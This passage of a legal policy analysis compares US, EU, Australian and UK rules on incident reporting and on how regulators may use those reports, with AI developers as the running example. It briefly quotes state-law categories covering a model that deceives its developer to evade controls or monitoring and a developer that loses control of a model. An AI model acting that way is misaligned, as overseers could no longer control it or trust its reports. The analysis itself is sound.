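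Supporters could point to several limits. Sharing is voluntary, and an agency may not require a company to provide indicators or make a federal contract depend on sharing. Agencies must destroy personal information they know is unrelated to a permitted use. Every two years, inspectors general must report on how agencies used the indicators, including how much irrelevant personal information companies sent and how often prosecutors relied on shared material. In July 2015, the Department of Homeland Security had warned senators that letting companies send data directly to any agency could sweep away privacy protections. Congress addressed part of that concern by tying immunity mainly to the department's own channel.

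These replies work well for the technical data Congress had in mind. The address of a rented server reveals little about anyone, but an AI developer's logs are much more personal, because people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and employers. If Anthropic shared the prompts that Moonshot fed to Claude, it would first have to find and remove the names and private conversations of Moonshot's own users, who did not know an American company held them. A standard that depends on what the company knows is weak when nobody has read the material. Congress could strengthen the standard for prompts by requiring companies to share only the passages that show the method and to have a person check anything that software could not clean.

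### Two lapses and a December deadline

CISA 2015 came with a ten-year limit, and Congress has struggled to renew it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The law expired |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress renewed it until January 30, 2026, in the bill that ended a government shutdown |
| January 31, 2026 | The second lapse began |
| February 3, 2026 | A spending law renewed it until September 30, 2026, with effect back to the first expiry |
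| September 2026 | A stopgap spending bill moved the deadline to December 11 |
| December 8, 2026 | House lawmakers introduced another stopgap, which would extend it again |

Under the U.S. Code's *Effective period*, information that a company shares before the act expires stays protected. Protection is less certain for information shared during a lapse. The February renewal applied retroactively from September 30, 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, so companies that shared during the first lapse eventually got protection, but they could not have counted on it at the time. If the hypothetical developer had finished its log review in October 2025, its lawyers would have had to guess whether Congress would later protect the report.

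Anthropic published its account of the espionage campaign on November 13, 2025, the day after the first lapse ended. Nothing suggests that it had waited for the law to take effect again, and it had probably finished coordinating with the authorities before the law's protections expired.

Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a long-term renewal. He wants an amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, and told Roll Call that it would prevent the government from "sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters". His complaint is about the agency CISA, which worked against online disinformation under President Biden. The Biden administration denied that this work had limited free speech and said it had ended anyway, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information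 sharing law* (Starks, 2026).

Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency that shares its initials. Peters has proposed a plain ten-year extension and also a version that would rename the law. CISA 2015 gives officials no power to pressure social media companies, though Paul may have a fair point about those who do. The act excludes protected speech from its definition of a threat, so a post about vaccines or an election could not normally become an indicator. Paul's amendment would add a new rule to the law rather than fix a fault in it.

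The Trump administration has asked for a straightforward renewal, although it shares Paul's view of the agency's past work. On November 1, 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year extension in the annual defense bill. The House version contained one, but the Senate version did not. The groups argued that AI had shortened the time between when a flaw is discovered and when attackers use it, so defenders needed legal certainty to share quickly. Their point about speed is sound, even though their members would benefit from the immunity. Waiting three days for a lawyer to work out whether the law is in force can hurt defenders more than a narrow definition does.

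*Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reported that the stopgap bill introduced on December 8 would fund the government and extend CISA 2015 until March 19, 2027. The House had not yet passed the bill, and CISA 2015 was due to expire that Friday. Democrats will take control of the Senate in January. Maggie Hassan, who is expected to lead the committee, co-sponsored Peters' plain ten-year extension.

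## Mandatory incident reports in the US and the EU

The schemes described so far are mostly voluntary. A legislature can instead require companies to report, and it may then see no reason to offer them protection in return.

Mandatory reporting works only if someone notices when a company fails to report, and a company that does report still decides how much to disclose. The constitutional rule in *Kastigar* covers only witnesses who could otherwise have refused to incriminate themselves, and the Supreme Court has held since 1906 that corporations have no such right. A company that must report therefore has only the protection a statute gives it. The main US law on cyber incidents gives companies a lot of protection, while the new laws on frontier AI give them very little.

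### What CIRCIA requires

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, but its reporting duties begin only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule. Hospitals, power companies and other "covered entities" will then have to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. They will have to report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Title 6 of the U.S. Code requires an incident report to include the incident's estimated dates, the weaknesses the attackers exploited and the defenses in place, which is much the same information a plaintiff's lawyer would want.

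CIRCIA may not apply to frontier developers. The U.S. Code limits it to companies in critical infrastructure sectors and leaves the exact definition of a covered company to the final rule. An AI developer could plausibly fall under the information technology sector, but the duty to report falls on the company that experiences the incident. If someone broke into a developer's network and stole a model, the developer might have to report it. In the espionage campaign of September 2025, the break-ins happened on the targets' networks, so any duty to report would have fallen on the targets, not Anthropic.

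A developer could still report voluntarily. The U.S. Code applies the same protections to voluntary reports of cyber incidents as to required ones. CIRCIA also has no expiry date, which should appeal to companies after CISA 2015 lapsed twice. But one important clause refers only to covered entities and covered incidents, so an enforcer might argue that it doesn't protect a developer outside the final rule.

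### Limits on regulators

CISA must share each report with other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours, so the firewall limits how agencies may use the reports but does not keep them within CISA. Federal officials may use the reports for the purposes that CISA 2015 allows and to prosecute crimes arising from a reported incident. When CISA warns other companies or the public, it must hide the identity of the victim that reported the incident.

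The central protection is a ban on regulatory use. Under the U.S. Code, no federal, state, local or tribal government may use information "obtained solely through reporting directly to the Agency" to regulate a reporting company's activities, and the ban expressly includes enforcement actions. It omits the word "lawful", which appears in the equivalent clause of CISA 2015 and gives enforcers an opening there.

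But CIRCIA's ban is narrower in one way, because it protects only the company that files the report or pays the ransom. If a hospital reported that its attackers had used a particular AI model, the ban would cover the hospital but not the model's developer. The list of permitted uses would still restrict what federal agencies could do with the hospital's report.

The word "solely" is also likely to cause disputes over derivative use. A regulator that read a hospital's report and then demanded its logs would say the evidence came from its own demand. The hospital seems to have the stronger argument, since the clause forbids any use of the information to regulate, but it would have to show that its report prompted the demand.

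The ban on using CIRCIA reports to regulate companies doesn't apply to a regulator that expressly lets companies meet its own reporting rule by filing with CISA. CISA's April 2024 proposed rule gives the example of the Transportation Security Administration, which already has the companies it regulates report incidents to CISA. The law also lets a company skip the CISA report if it sends similar information to another agency that has an agreement with CISA. The proposed rule doesn't count that agency's copy as a CIRCIA report, so the ban wouldn't cover it.

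So both ways of cutting duplicate paperwork can leave a company without its protection. But the paperwork is a burden. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) cites the federal government's count of 13 forms and 10 websites for reporting incidents. Of 22 agencies with reporting requirements, only three accepted another agency's form. A company that wants to keep information from its regulator might still prefer to fill in two forms.

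Healey argues that governments can't harmonize these rules until they work out why they need each report, since the purpose should determine the deadline and the questions. The same reasoning could help decide how to protect each report. CISA needs to know the attackers' methods within days so it can warn others, but a regulator judging a hospital's defenses can usually wait for a full investigation. Combining the two reports gives the regulator a hurried account and the hospital a reason to be vague with CISA.

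### Limits in court

CIRCIA also bars anyone from demanding the report in a lawsuit or using it as evidence in any federal, state or local proceeding. The same protection covers any document that the company created only to prepare the report. CISA 2015 does not protect indicators in this way.

CISA explains in its proposal that this protection is narrow. It covers drafts of the report and emails that employees send to check facts for it. It does not cover a forensic study of the incident, even if employees copied parts of the study into the form, because the company commissioned the study to find out what happened. FBI agents could not attach the report to a warrant application, but they could rely on the facts in it.

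As under CISA 2015, plaintiffs can't sue a company for submitting the report but can sue it over the incident. The bar on using the report as evidence still gives the company a modest benefit, because staff who write a report within 72 hours will get some things wrong, and plaintiffs couldn't present that report to a jury.

Public-records laws don't apply to the reports, and a company that submits one does not waive any legal privilege.

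### Answering a request or waiting for a subpoena

CISA may learn from a news story or another agency that a company has failed to report. It then asks the company for information. If the company answers properly, it gets the same protections as if it had reported on time.

If a company does not adequately answer CISA's first request for information within 72 hours, CISA's director can issue a subpoena. The director may give the subpoenaed information to the Attorney General or a federal regulator, who may use it to prosecute or penalize the company. CISA's proposal would also remove the other protections from this information, to encourage companies to report or to answer the first request.

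Suppose a regulator could fine a power company $5 million for the poor security that an incident report would reveal.

| What the company does | Can a federal regulator use its account to fine it? |
|---|---|
| Reports within 72 hours | No |
| Misses the deadline but answers CISA's request | No |
| Ignores the request and answers a subpoena | Yes |

The difference gives a company a strong reason to disclose an incident before CISA compels it to, but a weaker reason to meet the original deadline. The law sets no fine for a late report, and a company that doubts anybody will notice the incident can wait for CISA's letter and keep all of these protections. EPA is stricter, because it normally denies its penalty waiver to a company that waits until a regulator is about to find the violation.

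A company that waits also risks being barred from federal contracts, because CISA's proposal would have the director refer serious noncompliance to the official who can impose that ban. Anyone who knowingly lies in a report or an answer to CISA could go to prison for up to five years, and a company that defies a subpoena can be held in contempt of court. Before using these powers, the director must consider how hard it was to tell whether a reportable incident had occurred. Congress may have been right to be lenient about late reports, since even an old report can help CISA warn the next victim. But compliance with the 72-hour deadline will depend more on companies' willingness to obey the law than on the loss of protection.

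### The unfinished federal rule

Nobody has yet been able to test these incentives. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and held more public meetings in June 2026. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, thought the meetings might show how the agency would settle the main disputes. Many commenters had asked for a narrower rule with less paperwork.

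The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the government had not released the draft, so companies could not tell how much CISA had changed the rule. In the meantime, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

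### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 1, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite much of it. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026) reports that she signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

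Both laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident". New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
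4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior don't count.

California's list is nearly identical. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

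Very little of what companies report in ordinary threat sharing would qualify. In the espionage campaign of September 2025, human operators approved the break-ins, and Anthropic reported no deaths and no damage on that scale. The hypothetical developer that missed six weeks of similar attacks would not have to report them either. A developer that learned of a way around a safeguard, as in the Fable 5 episode, would have to report it only if somebody had used it to cause great harm. The fourth kind of incident requires no harm, but whether an event counts depends heavily on the developer's judgment of what its model was doing and how dangerous that was.

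California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe so. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul had proposed California's deadline, but legislators negotiated the shorter one. Under both laws, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to warn the appropriate authority, possibly the police.

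The standard report is short, and a developer could comply without explaining why its alarms failed. In New York, the developer must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, provide a "short and plain statement" of what happened and say whether the incident involved internal use of the model. California requires the same four things, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack.

### Who can see the state reports

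California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Although different offices receive reports and punish violations, the law doesn't keep the two functions separate. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), either office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. SB 53 doesn't limit what recipients may do with the reports.

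New York brings the two roles closer together. Its reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office may send them to other government bodies and "shall consider" sending them to the attorney general, who can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original act allowed up to $10 million and $30 million.

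New York's attorney general can sue developers for failing to report critical safety incidents and for failing to follow their own published safety frameworks, which must explain how they identify and respond to such incidents. An honest report could therefore help prove that a developer didn't follow its framework. Suppose a framework promises that staff will check every serious alarm within a day. Someone steals a model's weights and uses them in an attack that kills a patient, and the developer reports that an alarm about the theft went unread for six weeks. The report would meet the developer's duty to report the incident, but it would also give the attorney general evidence that staff missed the one-day deadline.

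The state penalty probably would not worry the developer much. Large developers by definition have annual revenues above $500 million, so a first penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A lawsuit from the patient's family could be a greater concern. The RAISE Act doesn't let them sue over a violation of the act itself, but it preserves their rights under other laws. The act exempts the reports from public-records requests but, unlike CIRCIA, doesn't bar their use in court, so the family's lawyers could ask the developer for its copy.

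A small penalty also does little to deter developers from failing to report an incident when the chance of discovery is low. New York requires all frontier developers to report, but its list of penalties covers only large ones, so smaller developers have even less to fear.

### Federal preemption

A December 2025 executive order tried to limit state AI laws by calling for Justice Department lawsuits against them and cuts in federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress to displace these two laws. Hochul still signed the final RAISE Act three months after the order.

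New York's state office may accept compliance with a federal reporting requirement that is at least substantially equivalent to its own, but the developer must then send New York a copy of each report when it files with the federal government. This could defeat a federal firewall. Even if Congress barred federal agencies from using a report against the developer that filed it, New York's attorney general might get the copy and use it. Congress could prevent this by binding the states as well, as it did in CIRCIA.

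### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of incidents. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Providers send their reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate.

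A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A campaign like the one in September 2025 could conceivably qualify if it used a model to steal Europeans' personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in EU law.

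The act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns "undue delay" into specific deadlines. The code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused and must show in some other way that it complies with the act. A company that signed has to send its first report within:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights
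- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm, including breaches of fundamental rights

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so the hypothetical developer would not be late just because it had overlooked the attacks for six weeks. But the code also calls for an analysis of the causes, including any safeguards that failed or that someone got around. That analysis would be far more useful to both other developers and an enforcer than New York's short statement.

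The Commission both receives the reports and imposes the fines. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but it does not prohibit them from using an incident report in a case against the company that sent it.

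EU case law may offer limited protection. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and documents from a company but could not force it to admit a violation. A developer might rely on this ruling to leave an admission of blame out of a report, but probably not to leave out facts such as the date the attacks began.

The duty to report has applied since August 2, 2025, although providers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The act set August 2, 2026 as the start of the Commission's power to fine providers.

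| | CIRCIA | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious cyber incident or ransom payment | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident, including a single death |
| Deadline | 72 hours, or 24 after a ransom payment | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
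| Receiving body | CISA | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and some national authorities |
| Enforcer | CISA, with the Justice Department in court | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Penalty for not reporting | No set fine; contempt for defying a subpoena | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
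| Secrecy | Exempt from public-records laws | Exempt from the state's public-records law | Exempt from the state's public-records law | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Limit on use against the reporter | No regulatory use, with exceptions, and no use in court | None | None | None in the act |
| Status in late 2026 | Waiting for the final rule | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | In force |

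### Whether the enforcer should read the report

One reason to let the enforcer read incident reports is that a developer whose carelessness contributed to a death should not escape a penalty because it reported the incident on time. Another is that the authority that can order a repair needs to know what went wrong. New York's legislators gave a further reason in the bill, finding that not all developers were voluntarily providing consistent and sufficient information. If a company has to report anyway, the public gains nothing extra by promising it leniency. EPA applies similar reasoning when it refuses to waive penalties for violations that a company found through legally required monitoring.

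The argument depends on the duty being clear enough for a company to know when it applies. It is clear for a ransom payment, but less so for a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer's engineers might think some odd behavior is worth reporting, while its lawyers might find good reasons why it falls short of the definition. If the report could lead to a penalty, the developer will usually follow its lawyers' advice. An outsider would find it hard to prove the lawyers wrong, because the evidence is on the developer's servers.

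Lawyers will also influence the reports that developers do send. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Berman and Oberfield (2025) observed in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that developers could limit their liability by hedging about what they controlled and what others controlled. The final law lets a large developer argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. That argument is fair in court, but in an incident report, a page about other companies' possible mistakes takes the place of facts that defenders could use.

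Nobody has measured how much this happens. California's law is less than a year old, and New York will not publish its first summary of incidents until 2028. Even a count of every report would leave out the incidents that developers decided they didn't have to report.

A law can require a company to report an incident and still limit how regulators use the report. Under Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, a company must notify the authorities of a serious data breach, but the authorities may use the notification in proceedings to fine the company only if it consents. They can still fine it based on other evidence. A similar rule would give a developer less reason to leave the six weeks out of its report.

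## Limited use of reports to intelligence agencies in Australia and the UK

Australia and the UK ask companies to report cyberattacks to an intelligence agency that has no power to fine them. The Australian Signals Directorate gathers foreign intelligence from communications, carries out hacking operations and helps Australian companies defend their networks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Both countries have promised to stop these agencies from becoming a source of evidence for regulators, Australia in a statute and the UK in a memorandum.

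### Why Australian companies held back

Some Australian companies were already wary before the large breaches of 2022. Rachel Noble, then head of the Directorate, said her staff had at times spent nearly a week negotiating with lawyers for basic data from a victim's network, according to iTnews' *ASD chief pushes incident response takeover laws to avoid chasing attack victims*. In the case she described, the Directorate could still offer only generic advice on day 14, and the victim was infected again three months later.

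In September and October 2022, hackers stole data on millions of customers of the telephone company Optus and the health insurer Medibank. Government ministers repeatedly criticized Optus after it disclosed its breach. In November, Noble called a limited safe harbor an "excellent idea", according to Mason and Baird's *Cyber spy backs hacking shield law* (2022). iTnews' *Gov needs to rebuild bridges with CISOs* (2023) reports that an opposition senator, James Paterson, later urged the government to make companies feel safe enough to share information during an attack.

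By 2024 the Australian Signals Directorate was receiving fewer reports, with less technical detail, especially from operators of critical infrastructure. It told a parliamentary inquiry that companies mainly feared other parts of government would use the information for regulatory action. In the Parliament of Australia's *Evidence to the Committee*, the Department of Home Affairs added that some companies routinely brought lawyers to their dealings with the government.

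Both agencies wanted a new law, and they gave impressions rather than figures. They may well have been right, but fear of regulators was only part of the explanation. iTnews' *ASD sees "frequency, richness" of cyber info sharing fall away* reports that the Directorate partly blamed the growth of cyber regulation, which had led companies to check what they were required to report and share nothing more. According to iTnews' *LockBit lessons drive Australia to stand up early IR sharing mechanism*, Lieutenant General Michelle McGuinness, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, said some companies still asked what the government could do for them. Limiting how officials use a report does not give a company that expects no help a reason to share.

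### What officials may do with a report

In November 2024 the Parliament of Australia passed two laws that created "limited use" rules. The *Intelligence Services and Other Legislation Amendment (Cyber Security) Act 2024* added rules for the Australian Signals Directorate to the Intelligence Services Act 2001. The *Cyber Security Act 2024* has similar rules for the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who organizes the government's response to major incidents. For example, the Directorate might help a telephone company remove an intruder while the Coordinator arranges for the states to replace customers' stolen driver's licenses.

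The rules protect information a company volunteers about an incident affecting it directly or indirectly. Its lawyers or security contractors can report for it. The Directorate's rules also cover attacks that have not happened yet, newly discovered vulnerabilities, and data the Directorate collects with the company's consent. A company that reports to the Coordinator must do business in Australia or be responsible for critical infrastructure there. It keeps the protection even if the incident turns out to be minor.

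Officials may pass on a report to the Directorate only for listed purposes, including:

- Helping the affected company respond
- Advising other organizations on how to prevent attacks
- Informing ministers
- Helping federal agencies respond, and also state agencies if their ministers have accepted the rules
- The work of Australia's intelligence agencies
- The work of federal enforcement bodies, such as the police and the financial regulators

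A separate clause narrows the last purpose. Nobody who receives the report from the Directorate may use it to investigate or take enforcement action against the company that supplied it for breaking the law, or to help someone else do so. The exceptions are crimes and breaches of the limited use rules. If a bank reports an intrusion, the police can use the report to look for the intruders, and a financial regulator can use it to keep payments running, but the regulator can't use it to fine the bank for weak security.

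The Australian rules, like CISA 2015, restrict what officials do with a report, whereas the American wall restricted who could see it. The Australian rules have no expiry date. Officials who break them face the ordinary secrecy offenses, and other people who break them can face a civil penalty.

These rules offer little protection against use for espionage. The Directorate can share a report for any of its own functions, and the limiting clause restricts only what it communicates to outsiders. A developer that reported an unrepaired flaw in another company's software would therefore be disclosing the flaw to an agency that also hacks foreign targets.

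### What happens in court

The government's copy of a report is inadmissible against the company in most criminal, civil and tribunal proceedings. This protection covers private negligence lawsuits as well as actions by regulators, so it goes further than CISA 2015. The Directorate's staff do not have to answer a subpoena about the report, and the public can't obtain it through a freedom of information request.

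Sending a report does not "otherwise affect" a company's claim of legal privilege. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the country's lawyers, wanted Parliament to state explicitly that disclosure does not waive privilege. It told the inquiry that sharing a document might be inconsistent with keeping it confidential, which can amount to a waiver.

The bar on evidence doesn't apply to royal commissions, coroners' inquiries, or prosecutions for lying to officials or obstructing them. The exception for coroners could matter to an AI developer if an attack on a hospital led to a death.

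The Australian rules let officials use a report to investigate other suspected crimes by the company that sent it, but prosecutors can't put the report in evidence. The police would have to prove the crime with other evidence, which they could use the report to find. The rules thus openly allow derivative use in criminal cases. Geomastery Advisory, a consultancy, told the inquiry that the rules would not create enough trust, partly because they did not rule out criminal prosecutions.

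The wording of this exception could also be disputed. It covers a breach of "a law that imposes a penalty or sanction for a criminal offence". Many regulatory statutes contain both civil penalties and crimes, so a regulator might argue that the exception covers even civil breaches of such a statute. A court would probably reject that reading because it would remove much of the protection Parliament intended, but a clearer clause would have settled the question.

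### Why limited use is not a safe harbor

In November 2023, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles promised a "safe harbour" for companies under attack, according to iTnews' *Gov to create safe harbour for companies under cyber attack*. The Australian Government later rejected that label. Its *Limited Use for the National Cyber Security Coordinator* (2026) has a section headed "Not a 'safe harbour'", which explains that a company doesn't escape liability by reporting and that regulators can use their own powers to demand information from it. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2024), if a regulator asks it for a report to use against the company, its staff will suggest that the regulator contact the company and will neither confirm nor deny that an incident occurred.

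Suppose the hypothetical developer that missed six weeks of attacks finds Australian organizations among the victims and calls the Directorate. The developer's lawyers would first have to decide whether the rules cover it, because the attackers broke into other organizations' networks. The developer could argue that the misuse of its model affected it indirectly. That is probably right, but the act doesn't explain how indirect the effect can be, so the lawyers could ask the Directorate for its view before sending the log review.

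If the rules do cover the report, their effect depends on who wants to use it and against whom.

| Who is interested in the six weeks | Can they use the government's copy? | What else could they do? |
|---|---|---|
| Police pursuing the attackers | Yes | Ask the victims for evidence |
| A regulator that thinks the developer misled customers about its monitoring | No, unless the conduct was a crime | Demand the developer's logs |
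| A victim suing the developer for negligence | No | Ask the court to order disclosure of the logs |
| Police investigating a crime by the developer | As a lead, but not as evidence | Get a search warrant |
| A financial regulator pursuing one of the developer's directors | Apparently yes | Demand the developer's logs |

The row about directors follows from the wording of the act. The ban on regulatory use and the bar on evidence both protect the "impacted entity", meaning the company, and neither mentions its directors or staff. The people who decide whether to report might therefore take on more risk than the company. As under CIRCIA, the ban on regulatory use protects only the company that supplied the information, so it would give the developer little protection if a hospital reported the attack first.

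A developer can lose the protection by sharing the same facts elsewhere. The limited use rules don't cover information that a company provides to comply with certain reporting laws, although reports of ransom payments have similar protections of their own. The rules also exclude facts that are already lawfully public, so if the developer published an account of the campaign, as Anthropic did in November 2025, regulators could use everything in it.

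The rules cover only information from which someone could reasonably identify the company. The Directorate can therefore share anonymous warnings widely, though frontier developers' reports are hard to anonymize.

The hardest case is a regulator that reads the report for a permitted purpose. Suppose a financial regulator reads it to help banks recover from the attacks and learns about the six weeks. A year later it demands the developer's logs, saying it acted on a newspaper story. The developer could argue that the regulator had used the report to help an investigation, which the act forbids. But the Directorate's rules, like CISA 2015, have no clause on derivative use and do not make the regulator prove where its suspicion came from. The Law Council of Australia's *Cyber Security Legislative Package Responses to questions on notice* (2024) warned that uncertainty about derivative use was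 likely to undermine the scheme.

Some industry groups wanted stronger protection. The Association of Superannuation Funds of Australia, which represents pension funds, asked Parliament to ban regulatory action over any incident that a company had reported to the Coordinator. That would have been a true safe harbor, and a very generous one, because even a company that had ignored basic security for years could have avoided regulatory action over an incident by reporting it. The Australian Institute of Company Directors thought the narrower rules struck the right balance.

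### Whether companies now report more

There is very little evidence on whether the rules have worked. KBI.Media's *Government Isn’t the ‘Fun Police’ Anymore* describes one organization that was reluctant to deal with the authorities until officials explained limited use. The explanation may have persuaded the organization, but this is a single case chosen by supporters of the scheme.

Before the law passed, the Australian Information Security Association asked its members which part of the government's cyber package would do the most good, and limited use came last. The association blamed the result on confusion among companies and in the media about what the rules did.

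The government does not appear to have published figures on voluntary reports before and after November 2024. Even a rise would be hard to interpret, because in May 2025 another part of the Cyber Security Act began requiring many businesses to report ransom payments. A company that has to report a payment might call the Directorate for help at the same time. Better evidence would be how soon companies call after detecting an attack and how much technical data they send, since the Directorate complained mainly about delays and missing detail.

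### The British promise

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law in the UK and can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company that calls the NCSC after a breach may therefore worry that the NCSC will tell the ICO.

The heads of the two bodies addressed that worry in a memorandum signed on September 12, 2023. It reaffirmed that the NCSC will never give the ICO information that an organization has shared with the NCSC in confidence without first seeking that organization's consent, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO and NCSC sign joint MOU setting out how they will work*. Computer Weekly reported that the NCSC must obtain this consent as well as seek it, and that the promise covers organizations whether or not they are victims. The hypothetical developer would therefore not have to argue that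 the attacks had affected it.

The NCSC will still remind a company of its regulatory duties, and any legal duty to notify the ICO applies whether or not the company consents to sharing its report with it. According to Tech Monitor, the ICO also gives the NCSC anonymous, combined data about attacks, along with details of nationally significant incidents. This poses less danger to companies than sharing in the other direction because the NCSC can't fine them.

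In September 2024 the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious crime, made the same promise about information from organizations it helps with cyber incidents. A company can therefore ask the agency for help without the agency telling the data regulator.

### How asking for help can reduce a fine

The memorandum also offers something close to a partial safe harbor. The ICO agreed to explore how it could show that "meaningful engagement with the NCSC will reduce regulatory penalties", as quoted in The Record's *UK businesses could escape data breach fines if they engage with NCSC*. It did not specify a percentage, so a British company cannot tell in advance how much contacting the NCSC would reduce its penalty. The EPA's penalty waiver is more predictable because a company can compare its own conduct with nine published conditions.

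A later case suggests that engaging with the NCSC can help reduce a fine. In March 2025 the ICO fined the software company Advanced £3.07 million, down from a provisional £6.09 million, over a ransomware attack that had disrupted health services. The ICO cited Advanced's engagement with the NCSC, the National Crime Agency and the National Health Service as one reason for the reduction. But it also considered other steps Advanced had taken to limit the harm, and the company agreed to settle, so it is unclear how much engagement with the NCSC contributed to the reduction.

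The discount also has a practical difficulty. To get it, a company has to tell the ICO that it worked with the NCSC, and the ICO may want details. The company can decide when to tell the ICO, and would presumably wait until it was already under investigation.

### A memorandum compared with a statute

Inside Privacy notes that the memorandum creates no legally binding obligations. If the NCSC broke its promise, the company could complain and might have a claim for breach of confidence, but it could not enforce the memorandum itself. The two agencies could also drop the promise without Parliament's approval. A memorandum could not bar evidence from court, as the Australian law does, because two agencies cannot decide what a court admits.

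| | Australia's rules for the Directorate | The NCSC's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute | Memorandum |
| Who qualifies | Companies that the incident affects, directly or indirectly | Any organization that shares information in confidence |
| Can the regulator read the report? | Yes, for permitted purposes | The ICO can, with the company's consent |
| Can the regulator demand the facts from the company? | Yes | Yes |
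| Is the government's copy inadmissible? | In most proceedings against the company | The memorandum can't make it so |
| Does reporting reduce a penalty? | The rules promise no reduction | Possibly |

The British promise has one advantage over the Australian rules. If the NCSC keeps it, the ICO doesn't see the report, so nobody has to work out later whether the report influenced an investigation. The Australian rules let a regulator read the report but require it to ignore what it learned in any enforcement action.

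The NCSC also has a strong interest in keeping its word because it depends on companies' trust. If it passed one victim's file to the ICO against the victim's wishes, many others would stop contacting it. This protects companies well in ordinary times, but less well after a scandal, when ministers want somebody to blame, as they did in Australia after the Optus breach. A developer that had failed to detect six weeks of state espionage would be in that position, and a statute would then protect it much better than a memorandum.

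The promise also names only one regulator. A bank might worry as much about the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms. Slaughter and May describes the National Crime Agency's version as near-identical, so it has the same limit.

### What the new British legislation would change

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would make more companies report incidents to regulators. They would have to send an initial notice within 24 hours of learning of a qualifying incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The NCSC would also receive these reports. The bill was not yet law in late November 2026, and the House of Lords was due to consider the latest amendments on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

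The NCSC's confidentiality would be less valuable to these companies, because they would have to give the regulator the basic facts anyway. It would still protect anything the required report leaves out. For example, a company could give the ICO a brief notice and then talk freely with the NCSC about why its alarms had failed.

The bill would apply to certain digital service providers, companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and data center operators. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet might count as a digital service provider if the service qualifies as cloud computing. Even then, as under CIRCIA, the developer might not have to report attacks on other organizations' networks.

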